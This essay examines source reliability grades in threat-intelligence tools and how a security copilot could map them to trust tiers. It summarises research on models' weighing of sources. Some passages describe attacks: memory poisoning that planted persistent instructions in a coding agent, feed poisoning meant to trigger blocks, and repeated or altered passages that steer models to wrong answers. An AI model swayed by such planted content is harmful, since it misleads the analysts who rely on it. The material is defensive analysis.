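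Limiting the confidence an import account can assign protects the database but changes what the number means. Suppose the vendor's report arrives with a confidence of 70 and its import account has a maximum of 50. OpenCTI stores 50, and on a scale that uses STIX's ranges, the B2 becomes a B3, even though nobody has found new evidence about the address. If the administrator set the limit because the vendor sometimes makes mistakes, the vendor's record counts against the report in both the letter and the digit.

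In Filigran's example, an imaginary company gives its local security teams a maximum confidence level of 70, and gives two of its three feeds maximums of 75 and 80. If either feed submits a mistake at its maximum, the local analysts can't correct it, and the lead team, which has a maximum of 100, has to. The company may want this, since the local analysts are mostly junior, but they are also the people most likely to know that an address belongs to the payroll supplier.

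A low confidence value, by contrast, is easy to overwrite. If an analyst checks the supplier's contract and lowers the confidence in the accusation against 203.0.113.40 to 10, the next feed that repeats the accusation at 50 will replace that value under Filigran's rule. Because the confidence value also determines who may edit an entry, the entries that analysts have refuted get the least protection.

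### What survives a conversion

OpenCTI can export the reliability letter in a STIX file, but only in its own custom field, x_opencti_reliability. OASIS allows software that doesn't recognise a custom field to ignore it or reject the file, and now discourages such fields. dogesec's *Representing Admiralty Codes in STIX Without Giving Up Interoperability*, a 2026 post, proposes using STIX markings instead. Markings are labels that usually tell recipients how they may share an object, such as the Traffic Light Protocol labels. dogesec publishes one marking for each letter and each digit, so any STIX user can attach and search for letters and digits separately.

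The proposal would preserve the whole grade among organisations that adopt it. But support for markings and extensions is optional in STIX, and dogesec's sample conversion removes the confidence number when it adds the markings. A recipient whose software doesn't recognise the markings would get neither the letter nor the digit. Keeping the confidence number alongside the markings would avoid this.

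| Conversion | B2 | F6 |
|---|---|---|
| Grade to MISP tags | Both marks remain | Both marks remain |
| MISP tags to a starting score, equal weights | 75 | 50, the same as C3 |
| Grade to STIX, standard properties only | B disappears, 2 becomes 70 | F disappears, no confidence value |
| Grade to OpenCTI | B on the author or report, 2 as a labelled number | F on the author or report, 6 as a labelled number or an empty field |
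| OpenCTI to other STIX software | The number remains, the recipient may ignore B | Any number remains, the recipient may ignore F |
| Grade to dogesec's markings | Both remain if the recipient supports them | Both remain if the recipient supports them |

A mistake in one converter can turn a claim of unknown credibility into a moderately credible one. Suppose a blog that appeared yesterday accuses 203.0.113.40, and an analyst correctly tags the post F6 in MISP because neither the source nor the claim can be judged. A script then exports the tags to STIX. MISP's values and STIX's confidence both run from 0 to 100, so the script copies the 50 behind the digit 6 into the confidence property. Under OASIS's table, 50 means "3 - Possibly true". The F is lost because STIX has no field for it. The recipient sees a possibly true accusation and can't find out that the analyst was unable to judge either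 the source or the claim.

The correct export would have left out the confidence property. The mistake would be easy to miss in testing because each of MISP's values for 1 to 5 falls in the STIX range for the same digit, and only the 6 changes. The script is invented, but anyone who exports grades can check for this mistake by sending a 6 through the whole chain and looking at what comes out.

### What a copilot sees when the fields are empty

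There is little evidence on how often feeds fill these fields. For *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2017), Kantor, Egan and colleagues interviewed eight experts with a set list of questions, spoke less formally with four more, and asked a panel to rank possible practices. They found no established way to encode confidence, although nearly everyone they consulted wanted a standard one. One system administrator had checked "an entry or so" in a feed and found no confidence field, but this is an anecdote from before STIX 2.1.

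Later documents suggest that the gaps persisted. CISA warned in 2021 that not all participants in its sharing programme would fill in the optional confidence score. Filigran cited inconsistent data as one reason for its change, because feeds could create objects without a confidence level. Neither organisation gave the percentage of fields left empty. A company can easily count the empty fields in its own feeds, and should do so before designing a copilot that relies on those fields.

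Software also handles missing grades in different ways. In a sample import from EclecticIQ's *STIX 2.1 Common Properties*, an indicator for an address has a source reliability of "null", meaning no value. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Set the Source Reliability of Enrichment Integrations*, Cortex XSOAR 6.14 gives A+ to any integration that looks up extra information and has no reliability setting. A+ is better than any grade on the Admiralty scale, and it applies until an administrator changes it. MISP's decay models can also have a default starting score for untagged indicators. If an administrator sets it at 80, an ungraded indicator starts above one graded B2.

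If a STIX object has no confidence value and no software fills the gap, a copilot that reads the raw object can't see that the field exists and the sender left it empty, so the accusation looks like a plain statement. The program that prepares the model's input can fix this by writing "source reliability: not assessed" and "credibility: not assessed" beside the claim, but it should never substitute a confidence value of 50.

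A filled confidence field also needs explanation, because a value of 70 could be the vendor's opinion of its own work, an analyst's grade of 2, the word "likely" converted to a number, or a higher number that an import limit has reduced. If the database still has the original grade, the program should pass on both marks in words, with the date and the name of whoever assigned them. If the database has only the 70, the program should report whose number it is and that the original scale is unknown.

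## Turning grades into trust tiers for a copilot's sources

A grade such as B2 helps a copilot decide how much to believe a report, but the copilot also needs a rule for what it may do at that level of belief. A trust tier groups sources under a fixed rule for what the copilot may conclude or do based on their reports.

The mapping below is an illustration, not a standard. It uses five permissions, and each one includes those before it:

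1. Mention: repeat the claim in an answer, marked as unverified.
2. Cite: use the claim as a reason for a verdict.
3. Alert: open a case for an analyst.
4. Propose: draft a block that an analyst has to approve.
5. Act: make a reversible change, such as cutting one machine off from the network, and report it afterwards.

| Source | Starting letter | Who can write to it | What raises or lowers the letter | Limit on its word alone |
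|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own telemetry, fields the sensor fills | A | The organisation's sensors | Lower after gaps, clock errors or a break-in on the machine that keeps the log | Act |
| Own telemetry, fields outsiders fill | F | Anyone who can send traffic or run a program | Stays at F | Mention |
| Government advisory | A | Agency staff and partners | Lower after retractions | Propose |
| Vendor report, the vendor's own observations | B | The vendor's analysts | The vendor's record on that subject | Propose |
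| Vendor report, attributions and unexplained lists | C | The vendor's analysts and anyone they copied | Higher once the vendor explains how it knows | Alert |
| Partner feed, named member | C | The member's staff and automated exports | The member's record; lower if it re-exports other feeds unchecked | Alert |
| Open feed | F | Volunteers, companies and, on some feeds, anyone who signs up | The record of each account | Mention |
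| Analyst's remark in an old ticket | C | Employees | Higher if the remark gives its evidence | Alert |
| Outsider's email in a ticket | F | Anyone | The sender's record, after a call to confirm who sent it | Mention |
| Web page | F, unless the author already has a letter | Anyone | The author's record | Mention |
| Copilot's stored note | That of the weakest source behind it | The copilot and the author of anything it has read | F if the origin is missing | Same as that source, but never Act |

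An outside source's limit changes with its letter. The limit is Propose for an A or B, Alert for a C, and Mention for anything else. No outside source ever reaches Act, because even an agency that knows who runs a server can't know that the company's payroll depends on it. The company's own sensors can show that a laptop is encrypting thousands of files, and cutting off the laptop for an hour does little harm if the cause turns out to be a backup.

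A poor digit lowers the limit, so if the payroll supplier's contract contradicts an agency's advisory, the copilot should ask someone to check rather than propose a block. A good digit doesn't raise the limit, because the confirmation comes from another source with its own limit.

The table covers only claims that something is malicious. Claims that something is harmless need a stricter rule, since attackers benefit most when a copilot closes an alert. No outside text should be enough on its own to close an alert, whatever letter grade its author has.

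In the payroll case, none of the five texts about 203.0.113.40 lets the copilot propose a block. The open feed and the two blogs start at F. The vendor's appendix gets a C because it is an unexplained list, and the old ticket also gets a C. The copilot can therefore alert an analyst and suggest asking the vendor how it knows. If the vendor answers that its researchers found attack software on the machine, the claim moves up a row and the copilot can propose the block. Depending on the rules for corroboration, several weak sources may together justify more than each does alone. Because salary records may leak during the wait for the vendor, a company could reasonably allow proposals at C for its most sensitive servers. An analyst would still have to approve them.

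### What the letter describes

A letter grade should describe the author of a claim, because one platform may carry claims from hundreds of authors. OODA Loop's *Advancing cybersecurity through automated indicator sharing* (2016) relays the reasoning behind the design of the US government's Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) service, which was that such a service can offer only two of volume, speed and validation. The government gave up validation, partly because recipients would validate the indicators themselves anyway. According to CISA's *AIS FAQs*, in version 2.0 the agency no longer gives participants' submissions a confidence score and adds an opinion value instead. Indicators from CISA and from unknown participants can arrive through the same service, but only those that CISA wrote should get CISA's letter.

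A source's letter grade should also depend on the subject. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) scores a source's authority by its relation to the thing it measures. Active Directory, the database in which many companies keep their user accounts, gets 1.00 for data about accounts. A list of machines inferred from a network scan gets 0.75, an analyst's estimate 0.50 and an unverified value 0.20. Active Directory should not get 1.00 for data about who runs an outside server.

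Vendors are harder to grade because their strengths are less obvious. Suppose a vendor reports that its researchers found attack software on 203.0.113.40, that the software steals passwords, and that the group Tin Lantern runs it. The vendor has examined the machine and the software, so it gets a B for the first two claims. The third claim is an inference about people the vendor has never seen, so the vendor gets a C for it. Each claim also needs its own digit, because a mistake about Tin Lantern would be only weak evidence that the vendor is wrong about the software stealing passwords.

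A source with no record should have no number, neither MISP's 50 nor the 0.20 for unverified values. In the table, F has the same limit as E, so a source graded E gains nothing by opening a new account. But someone should still look for the earlier work of an author graded F, a step already taken for an author graded E.

The copilot's notes do not get a higher trust tier just because the copilot wrote them. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a vulnerability Cisco found in the coding agent Claude Code that let a routine developer workflow plant persistent instructions. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06* lists defences that include scoring the origin of each memory entry and letting unverified entries decay.

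### Updating a letter from a track record

A starting letter is a guess, and a source's record should gradually replace it. One way to do this is to treat the source's accuracy as an unknown proportion and describe the company's belief about it with a Beta distribution. If every accuracy from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at first, then after some reports have proved correct and others wrong:

accuracy ~ Beta(correct + 1, wrong + 1)

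average estimate = (correct + 1) / (correct + wrong + 2)

The average alone would hide how much evidence there is. A more cautious figure is the accuracy that the source exceeds with 95% probability. Suppose the company requires a cautious figure of 0.90 for an A, 0.70 for a B and 0.50 for a C. (The Admiralty scale has no such numbers, so the company has to choose them.)

| Settled reports | Average estimate | Cautious figure | Letter |
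|---|---|---|---|
| 8 correct, 2 wrong | 0.75 | 0.53 | C |
| 80 correct, 20 wrong | 0.79 | 0.73 | B |

Both sources have been right 80% of the time, but the first could easily have been lucky. A source that falls short of a C should usually stay at F, and should get a D only when its record makes it at least 95% likely that its accuracy is below 0.50. Otherwise a newcomer with two correct reports would look like a bad source only because its record is short.

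Finding out which reports were correct is harder than the calculation. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) cites a finding by Bouwman and others that vendors overlap by only 2.5–4.0%. A company therefore can't verify most of one vendor's claims by looking them up in another's reports, and it can't count a missing entry as a mistake. It will mostly settle claims that are easy to check, such as whether a file is malicious. Police rarely seize a server and reveal who ran it, so a vendor's record on attribution may stay too short to justify a better letter grade.

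Records also go out of date. *LRCTI* (2025) criticises an earlier scoring model for assuming that a source's credibility stays fixed. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, graded 300 websites from 25,141 of their articles and gave recent articles more weight:

weight = 1 / (year of the site's newest article − year of this article + 1)

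Their program matched the expert ratings of the sites' factual accuracy 90% of the time without weights and 95% with them. Some of the gain may have another cause, because the unweighted version used raw counts of accurate and misleading articles while the weighted version used proportions. Weighting is still sensible. Suppose the vendor with 80 correct reports and 20 wrong ones made 60 of the correct reports last year and all the others this year. Halving the weight of last year's reports leaves 50 correct and 20 wrong. The cautious figure drops from 0.73 to 0.62, and the vendor's letter drops from B to C.

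### How an attacker gets a good record

Under these rules, a source earns a B after 8 correct reports and no mistakes, and an A after 28. An attacker can reach 28 in an afternoon by copying known malicious addresses from a public list to a feed that accepts anyone. The attacker's 29th report falsely lists the payroll supplier's server as malicious. When the company discovers the lie, the cautious figure drops only to 0.85, so the attacker still has a B and the copilot may still propose blocks based on the attacker's reports. The formula counts a deliberate lie about a vital server as one mistake in 29, the same as a typo that flags an unused address.

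A company can make this harder. It can count only reports that nobody else had published first, although attackers could then report old servers of their own. It can also refuse to grade an account above C until it has identified the owner, and move a source straight to E when it finds deliberate deception, whatever the average. But no formula based on a source's record can distinguish an honest source from one that has behaved well for a year to prepare for one lie, because their records will be the same.

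Sometimes an attacker can borrow another source's record instead. *SourceBroken* (2025) examines SourceRank, a public score for open-source software packages that several research projects had used. A malicious package can include a legitimate package's link, which alone lets the attacker manipulate 5 of the 18 measures behind the score. A program that updates letter grades should count only outcomes the company has settled itself, not details a source supplies about itself.

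### Language models as graders of sources

Few companies have the staff to grade every website a copilot finds, so they may want the model to do it. The best evidence on model ratings comes from news sites. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, gave nine models the domain names of 7,523 news sites and asked for a credibility rating from 0 to 1, or −1 if the model didn't know the site. The figures come from the paper's February 2025 revision, and the models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, date from 2024.

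On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the average rank correlation between two models was 0.79, but between a model and human experts it was only 0.50. So a second model's agreement is poor evidence that the first is right. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models summarise descriptions of the sites from similar training data, which would explain why they share mistakes. Yang and Menczer also warn that someone could influence the ratings by publishing fake reviews of news sites.

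Larger models more often declined to rate an obscure site, while smaller ones made more errors. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. Declining is better for a copilot, since a grade of F means "I don't know this source". Prama and Islam, in *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, found the same difference between large and small models on 20 news outlets.

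Showing the model some of a site's content may help, but it creates another weakness. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three models the homepages of 2,302 outlets. The models agreed with the rating company NewsGuard on 85–97% of the unreliable outlets, but GPT-4o mini also called 33% of the reliable ones unreliable. Of the outlets that another rating service placed in the middle, GPT-4o mini called 75% unreliable and Gemini 1.5 Flash about half. The models had to choose between "reliable" and "unreliable", and neither label fit these outlets. But middling sources are common in threat intelligence, and what the copilot may do depends on whether a source gets a B or a D.

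The models in that study associated reliable outlets with a neutral tone and unreliable ones with sensational language. This works reasonably well for news because many bad outlets are sensational, but a forged threat report can be as neutral in tone as a real one. *DataRecycle* (2026) describes an automated source score with the same weakness, since it rewards citations, dense information and neutral language, all of which an attacker can easily add. Its designers intend it only for ranking documents, not for estimating the probability that a claim is correct.

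A newer field study, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), is more encouraging. It found that fact-checking notes written by models for the social network X cited better-rated websites than notes written by people. The comparison includes only the 68% of model notes and 35% of human notes that cited at least one rated site. The result suggests that current models can find reputable sources on public topics, but it isn't evidence that they can judge a brand-new blog.

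People should assign the starting letters, which is feasible because most companies rely on a few dozen regular sources. A program can then update the letters as the sources' claims prove true or false. A model can draft the case for a new source's grade, much as an instruction file on SkillsMP has an assistant list the evidence, justify each mark in a sentence or two and suggest checks for weak grades. But a model should never raise a source's letter because of a text it is reading, since the text may have been written to persuade it.

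### KGV: a model that checks claims

Models may be more useful for the digit. *KGV* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) checks the claims in a threat report against other reports. A language model first extracts the report's main points about who attacked, how and when. It splits these into single claims and reduces each to a subject, relation and object, such as "APT43, uses, compromised emails". The system then searches a network of paragraphs from related reports for matching facts, and the model decides whether they support the claim.

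The team tested KGV on 864 claims from 200 reports. It scored 0.981 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a system's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. GPT-4 alone scored 0.924. Both scores look less impressive given that 653 of the claims were true. If the test counts true claims as the positives, a program that called every claim true would score 0.86.

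The test also made the task easier than it is in real work. A language model wrote the false reports, which people then checked and edited, and each test report came with four others about the same hacking group. Wu and colleagues describe all 800 of these reference reports as reliable, but in their appendix they count 453 of the 1,000 reports as erroneous. Of those, 83 are among the 200 test reports, so the other 370 would have to be among the references.

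A more serious problem for a defender is that KGV can treat missing evidence as an error. In one published example, it found nothing about whether the hacking group BlackTech "establishes persistence" (keeps its access to a victim's systems) and marked the claim as an error. The Admiralty scale gives a 6 to a claim that can't be compared with other information, but KGV in effect gave this one a 5. It would also mark the first report of a new kind of attack as an error. A copilot could use such a system to find contradictions, but the program should translate "no support found" into "not assessed".

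The data also supports grading claims separately. Even if all 211 false claims came from the 83 flawed reports, and those reports had the average number of claims, about four in ten of their claims were true. Grading each report as a whole would have discarded these true claims along with the false ones.

### Tiers that others have published

Vendors and practitioners have published parts of such a mapping. SANS, a security training organisation, adapts the Admiralty letters to threat intelligence and gives an A to "verified technical indicators", such as file hashes from trusted sandboxes (isolated machines that run suspicious files and record what they do). This mixes the two marks, because the letter should grade the source and "verified" describes the claim. Cyware's *CTIX Confidence Score Engine* makes confidence in the source one of four inputs to a weighted average from 0 to 100, where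 100 suggests that an indicator is highly malicious and 0 that it is safe. On this scale, distrust of a source could lower the score and make the indicator look safer, when it should only make the source's claim that the indicator is malicious less informative.

*Scoring Models*, part of one practitioner's project, is closer to the table above because it ties each letter grade to permitted uses. An A source may support detection rules, a B source is useful for context and hypotheses, and a C source may be used only for watchlists unless someone corroborates it. It also forbids merging the scores for source, claim and confidence into one number.

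The nearest published system is CG-CTI, which Kekatos, Curcă and colleagues (2026), in *From Sandbox to Enforcement*, built on OpenCTI with Romania's national cyber-security directorate. Among the eight other systems in their comparison, they found none that lets a confidence rating decide whether a program may act. CG-CTI starts from what a sandbox records and sorts each object into one of three classes:

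| Status | Evidence | What may happen |
|---|---|---|
| Corroborated | At least one source besides the sandbox reports the same thing | Eligible for automatic blocking |
| Attested | Sandbox only, but it saw the behaviour directly or the object is a lasting technique | An analyst reviews it |
| Observed | Sandbox only, and just a passing trace such as a contacted address | Context only |

A program sets the status, and a language model only writes the summary afterwards, so persuasive text in a document can't trigger a block by influencing the model. In a test on 35 malware samples, 48 of 489 objects (9.8%) qualified for automatic blocking. That share depends heavily on the test, because 34 of the 48 were file hashes that the system looked up in the same public collection the samples came from. Only the other 14, all network indicators, had independent support. The team did not connect the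 blocking decisions to a working firewall.

CG-CTI treats single sources more strictly than the table above does, since even the sandbox's own observation can't trigger a block by itself. But it is more lenient about the second report, which can be a single entry in an open feed. Malware often contacts harmless addresses, for example to test its internet connection. If a sample contacts the payroll supplier's server and an attacker lists that server in the feed, CG-CTI would make the server eligible for automatic blocking. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a poisoned entry could promote a harmless object, and consider agreement between an organisation's own sensors more robust than a single feed entry.

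## Whether models weigh passages by the stated source

A tier table limits actions that a program controls, such as drafting a block. The copilot's written verdict is harder to control, because the model has read every retrieved passage and may rely on any of them. If it gives a day-old blog as much weight as a national agency, an analyst who trusts the verdict may approve a bad block even though the program followed its rules.

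To weigh a passage by its source, a model must be able to do three things. It must identify how reliable the source is, from training or from information someone has supplied. If that information is a grade such as B or F, it must interpret the grade correctly. It must also adjust how much the passage influences its answer. A model can have one of these abilities without the others, so the remedy depends on which is missing. A grade helps a model that has no information about a source, but it does little for one that can already identify the source as bad and uses it anyway.

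### Two passages that disagree

The simplest test is to show a model two contradictory passages that otherwise differ only in who wrote them. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, did this with 373 fictional entities, such as people, places and organisations, so that no model could know the right answer from training. They changed one detail at a time, such as a nationality or a budget, to make 7,440 pairs of equally plausible descriptions. The model saw both descriptions as tables and answered a multiple-choice question about the detail. The sources, also fictional, were newspapers and government offices in invented towns, people with common names, and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505.

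The researchers asked each question with and without the sources and compared the model's probabilities:

source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

P(A) is the probability that the model gives to answer A. Suppose P(A) is 50% when neither table has a source, and 58% when a civil registry supplies A and a social media user supplies B. The model's preference for the registry is then 8 percentage points. Subtracting the 50% removes any preference the model has for the answer itself. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders, because a model may favour an option based on its position.

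Of 13 open-weight models tested (models whose files anyone can download), 11 preferred passages from governments and newspapers to passages from individual people and social media users. Overall, governments ranked above newspapers. All 13 models also preferred a passage with a source to one marked "No source available". This ranking is roughly what a designer would want, but the models also favoured social media accounts with more followers, and an attacker can buy followers.

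Asking a model which sources it prefers is a poor substitute for observing its behaviour. Schuster and colleagues asked each model which of two sources was more credible, without showing it any passages, and compared the replies with its earlier behaviour. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the model gave the same preference more strongly when asked. In 38, it clearly preferred one source when asked and the other when it had to answer a question.

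When two tables are equally plausible, they often don't justify any answer. The models mostly preferred the right kind of source, but they were poor at withholding an answer in such cases. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 4%, with or without named sources. Qwen2.5 32B gave it the highest, at 59.4% without sources and 45.8% with them.

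### Repetition against authority

The preference for official sources was easy to reverse. Schuster and colleagues paired a claim from a government source with a contradictory one from social media, and strengthened the social media side in three ways.

| How the social media claim appears | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.90 points |
| One user, with the same table twice | 30.04 points |
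| Two users, named together above a single table | 6.17 points |

Every model switched from the government's claim to the social media claim when the table appeared twice, even if the same user had supplied both copies. The models still preferred the government when two users shared one table. The second copy had about five times the effect of the second user, although only the second user could be new evidence. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, initially preferred government to social media by only 3.4 points, and repetition moved it by 33.2 points.

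The researchers then told the models to assess the credibility of each source and not to let simple repetition influence them. This weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original order. (Extra training worked better on the one model they tried.)

Suppose a government advisory confirms that 203.0.113.40 belongs to the payroll supplier, while two blogs carry the same paragraph accusing it. These models would probably favor the blogs' claim. The effect may be smaller in a real copilot, because the researchers measured the probability of a single answer token and did not let the models reason before answering. Real copies also tend to differ in wording, whereas the experiment repeated its tables exactly.

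A program could show the paragraph once with both blogs' names above it. That should remove most of the effect of repetition, but the figure of 6.17 suggests that models would then give little weight to the blogs' agreement, even if the two had separate evidence. The models seem to respond to the amount of text supporting a claim and hardly at all to the number of sources.

### One bad source and nothing to contradict it

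A copilot investigating a new address may find only one text about it, so it has no better source to prefer. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) tested both this case and direct conflicts between sources in *The SMeL Test* (short for Synthetic Media Literacy). They had GPT-4o write documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in seven styles, including an encyclopedia, a newspaper, a Reddit post, fan fiction and an unattributed conspiratorial rant. They labeled each document with its supposed source and mixed in irrelevant web pages. They prompted the models to judge the sources and ignore any untrustworthy ones.

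Each model was given three tasks. In the first, only a bad source contained the answer, and the model was supposed to say that it didn't know. In the second, a good source and a bad one gave slightly different figures, and the model was supposed to give the good source's figure. In the third, the model had to summarise a subject without using facts from the bad source. The table shows how often each model failed when the bad source was the unattributed rant and the good source, if any, was the encyclopedia.

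| Model | Only the rant | Rant against encyclopedia | Summary with both available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2% | 32.5% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 11.2% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 2.7% | 8.0% |
| o4-mini | 99.7% | 2.7% | 26.8% |
| o3 | 100.0% | 1.8% | 42.2% |

OpenAI's o3 almost always chose the encyclopedia over the rant, so it could tell them apart. But when it had only the rant, it repeated the rant's figure every time, despite the instruction to ignore such sources. This second case is more dangerous for a copilot, because an F6 post about a brand-new address may well be the only post about it.

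The first column may slightly overstate the danger. A model could pass only by abstaining, so one that repeated the figure with a clear warning presumably failed too, even though the tier rules above allow a copilot to mention an unverified claim if it marks it as unverified.

The scoring also penalised caution. In a version of the test that used real news, Ahdritz and Kleiman paired Reuters articles with articles on the same events from unreliable sites, and inserted a contradiction about a trivial detail, such as the colour of someone's shirt. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 24% of the time, but 22% of its answers were "I don't know", so it gave a wrong answer about 2% of the time. When the researchers asked for an explanation, its answers typically rated Reuters as more trustworthy but still declined to choose. They count this as a failure to use the model's knowledge, which is fair in a quiz, but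 a security analyst could use an answer that reports the disagreement and identifies the better source.

The summary task is closest to a copilot's daily work, and o3 did much worse on it than on the direct conflicts. A model writing a summary has many chances to include a detail that nothing contradicts. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a fan-fiction document was not a factual source, then named the story's invented grant programme in its summary. Another language model judged whether each summary had used the bad source, so the exact rates depend partly on its judgments.

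Models that reason at length before answering did much better in the conflicts. Size alone did not consistently help, since the larger Gemma and Llama models were not clearly better than the smaller ones.

### Reliable sites and popular sites

Checking whether a model repeats a claim is a crude measure, because the model can also move part of the way towards it. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the change. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as a country's pupil-teacher ratio in a given year, and recorded its reply. They then told it that a named news site had given a different answer and asked it to answer again. The site's answer was the true figure multiplied by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3.

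The 132 sites were real. The researchers took their reliability scores from a composite of several organisations' ratings, and chose equal numbers of more and less reliable sites at each of three levels of popularity. They ran about 670,000 trials on 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their main measure of a model's response to sources has two steps:

update = |first answer − second answer|

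source discernment = rank correlation between the update and the site's reliability

A score of 0 means that reliability made no difference, and a positive score means that the model tended to move further for more reliable sites. The 13 models scored between 0.019 and 0.06. Across all of them, how far a model moved had a correlation of about 0.03 with reliability and 0.07 with popularity. Both correlations are tiny, but responding to popularity is unhelpful for a copilot, because a small, unknown research team may be the first to examine an attacker's server.

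The main measure uses the question's own units, so changing an answer about a country's population by a million counts as a larger update than any change to a percentage. Even a model with perfect judgement would score well below 1. But the researchers also compared pairs of trials with the same question and the same degree of error, and counted how often the more reliable site produced the larger update, with ties counted as half. The models scored 0.51 or 0.52. A score of 0.52 means that the more reliable site produced the larger update in only four more pairs per 100 than the less reliable site did. The near-zero result on the main measure is therefore not just a product of the units.

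Newer and larger models were better at judging claims but not at weighing sources. GPT-5 kept a correct first answer 92% of the time when a site contradicted it, the best result in the study. It was also the best at shifting its answer further when a claim brought it closer to the truth. But it scored 0.032 on source discernment, below GPT-4o's 0.06. The researchers found the same pattern when they matched older models with newer ones and small models with large ones.

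Judging claims is valuable when the model knows something about the subject. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that, across combinations of models and question sets, models used outside information best on subjects where their first answers were accurate. A copilot has no accurate first answer about the IP address 203.0.113.40, so it most needs the source in the situation where these models used outside information least well.

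### Misjudging a source, or ignoring the judgement

If models respond poorly to sources, they may not know which sites are reliable, or they may know but not apply that knowledge. To separate these explanations, Ashkinaze and colleagues prompted the model to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering again. The prompt also told it to change its answer significantly for a highly reliable source and minimally for a less reliable one.

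The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the sites' actual reliability scores, so the models often misrated the sites. Their updates had a correlation of 0.46 with these ratings, so they also applied the ratings rather loosely. Giving a model the correct grade would address only the first problem.

The 0.46 probably overstates how much the rating influences the answer. The model had already seen the site's claim when it rated the site, so it may have given a low rating because the claim looked wrong. In that case, the rating and the update would be correlated even if the rating had no influence on the answer. The NATO rule that officers grade the source and the claim separately is meant to prevent this mistake. Collecting the ratings before showing the model any claims would avoid the problem.

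With the rating prompt, source discernment was 0.089, compared with roughly 0.03 overall, a clear improvement but still very low. Another prompt described the task as Bayesian updating, in which the model combines its earlier belief with new evidence according to how strong that evidence is. This also made the models more responsive to reliability, but they changed their answers too much and more often abandoned correct ones. Asking the model to check first whether its original answer was correct made it better at keeping correct answers. Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved two of the scores for judging claims.

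In the basic prompt, a user merely asserts that a site said something, and the model might reasonably doubt the user. The researchers therefore tested two other versions on GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini. One said that a web search had verified the site's statement, and the other presented the statement as a retrieved snippet. Neither version significantly changed how the models responded to reliability.

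### What a written label adds

In all the tests so far, the model had to infer a source's quality from its name, web address or type, whereas an Admiralty grade states the quality outright. Yang and colleagues came closest to testing such a grade when they attached reliability labels to web-search results they had altered to support a wrong answer.

The experiment used 418 factual questions and six of the 14 models from the main experiment. Every search result had an added field stating its reliability or its source, and the models were told to consider this field when choosing an answer. The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer on average.

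| Label on the altered results | Adoption of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
| Reliability "Low" | 70.3% |
| Reliability "High" | 74.9% |
| Reliability 0.10 | 71.5% |
| Reliability 0.50 | 71.8% |
| Reliability 0.95 | 73.7% |
| Source "Reuters" | 72.2% |
| Source "X" | 71.1% |

All six models adopted the wrong answer less often with "Low" than with "High". On the same questions, the difference between the two labels was 4.4 percentage points, too large to put down to chance. The models therefore respond to a simple label to some extent, but they still used results labeled unreliable about seven times in ten.

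The results are less encouraging for a finer scale. The difference between 0.95 and 0.10 was only 2.3 points on the same questions, and it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For GPT-5.4 mini, adoption fell from 72.0% without a label to 67.2% with "Low" and 68.1% with "High". The model seems to have become more careful because it was given a label and told to consider it, almost regardless of which label it was. Without the instruction, no label had a significant effect on the average, so designers who add grades to a prompt without explaining how to use them should expect little effect.

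The answer's plausibility affected adoption much more than the source label did. In the main experiment, models adopted a plausible wrong answer 68.0% of the time, compared with 36.9% for an invented name or an absurd number and 12.6% for an answer to a different question. This greater effect of content fits the progress that Ashkinaze and colleagues found in newer models. But an attacker's claim that the payroll supplier's server is malicious would be plausible, so sensitivity to plausibility may not stop a model from adopting it.

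The experiment may have made labels look weaker than they are, because every result in a search had the same label and the model never had a "High" passage to prefer over a "Low" one. In this respect it resembles the task in which o3 had only the rant, and it doesn't show how well labels would settle a conflict between passages.

The prompt also required a short final answer. A model that thought an answer was 40% likely might still give it for lack of a better one, so a label could have lowered its confidence without changing its reply. Some models did question the altered results in their reasoning before repeating them. Samet's captains lowered their average estimate from 0.74 to 0.40 when the letter in the rating fell from A to E and the number stayed at 3. If a model did the same, the count of adopted answers might barely change, but a company that blocks addresses at 0.70 would no longer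 block the address.

### Which models, and how to test Admiralty grades

The studies cover different generations of models, and only one of them used an explicit reliability label.

| Study | Newest models tested | How the model learned about the source |
|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Gemma 3 | Invented name of a recognisable type |
| Ahdritz and Kleiman | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini | Source label and writing style |
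| Ashkinaze and colleagues | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Name of a real news site |
| Yang and colleagues, label experiment | GPT-5.4 mini, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B | Reliability label or source name |

The models in the first three rows date from 2024 and 2025. Those in the last row are newer but small or medium-sized. Yang and colleagues didn't test labels on the four stronger models in their study, including Claude Opus 4.8, so the experiment can't show whether a stronger model would follow a grade more closely.

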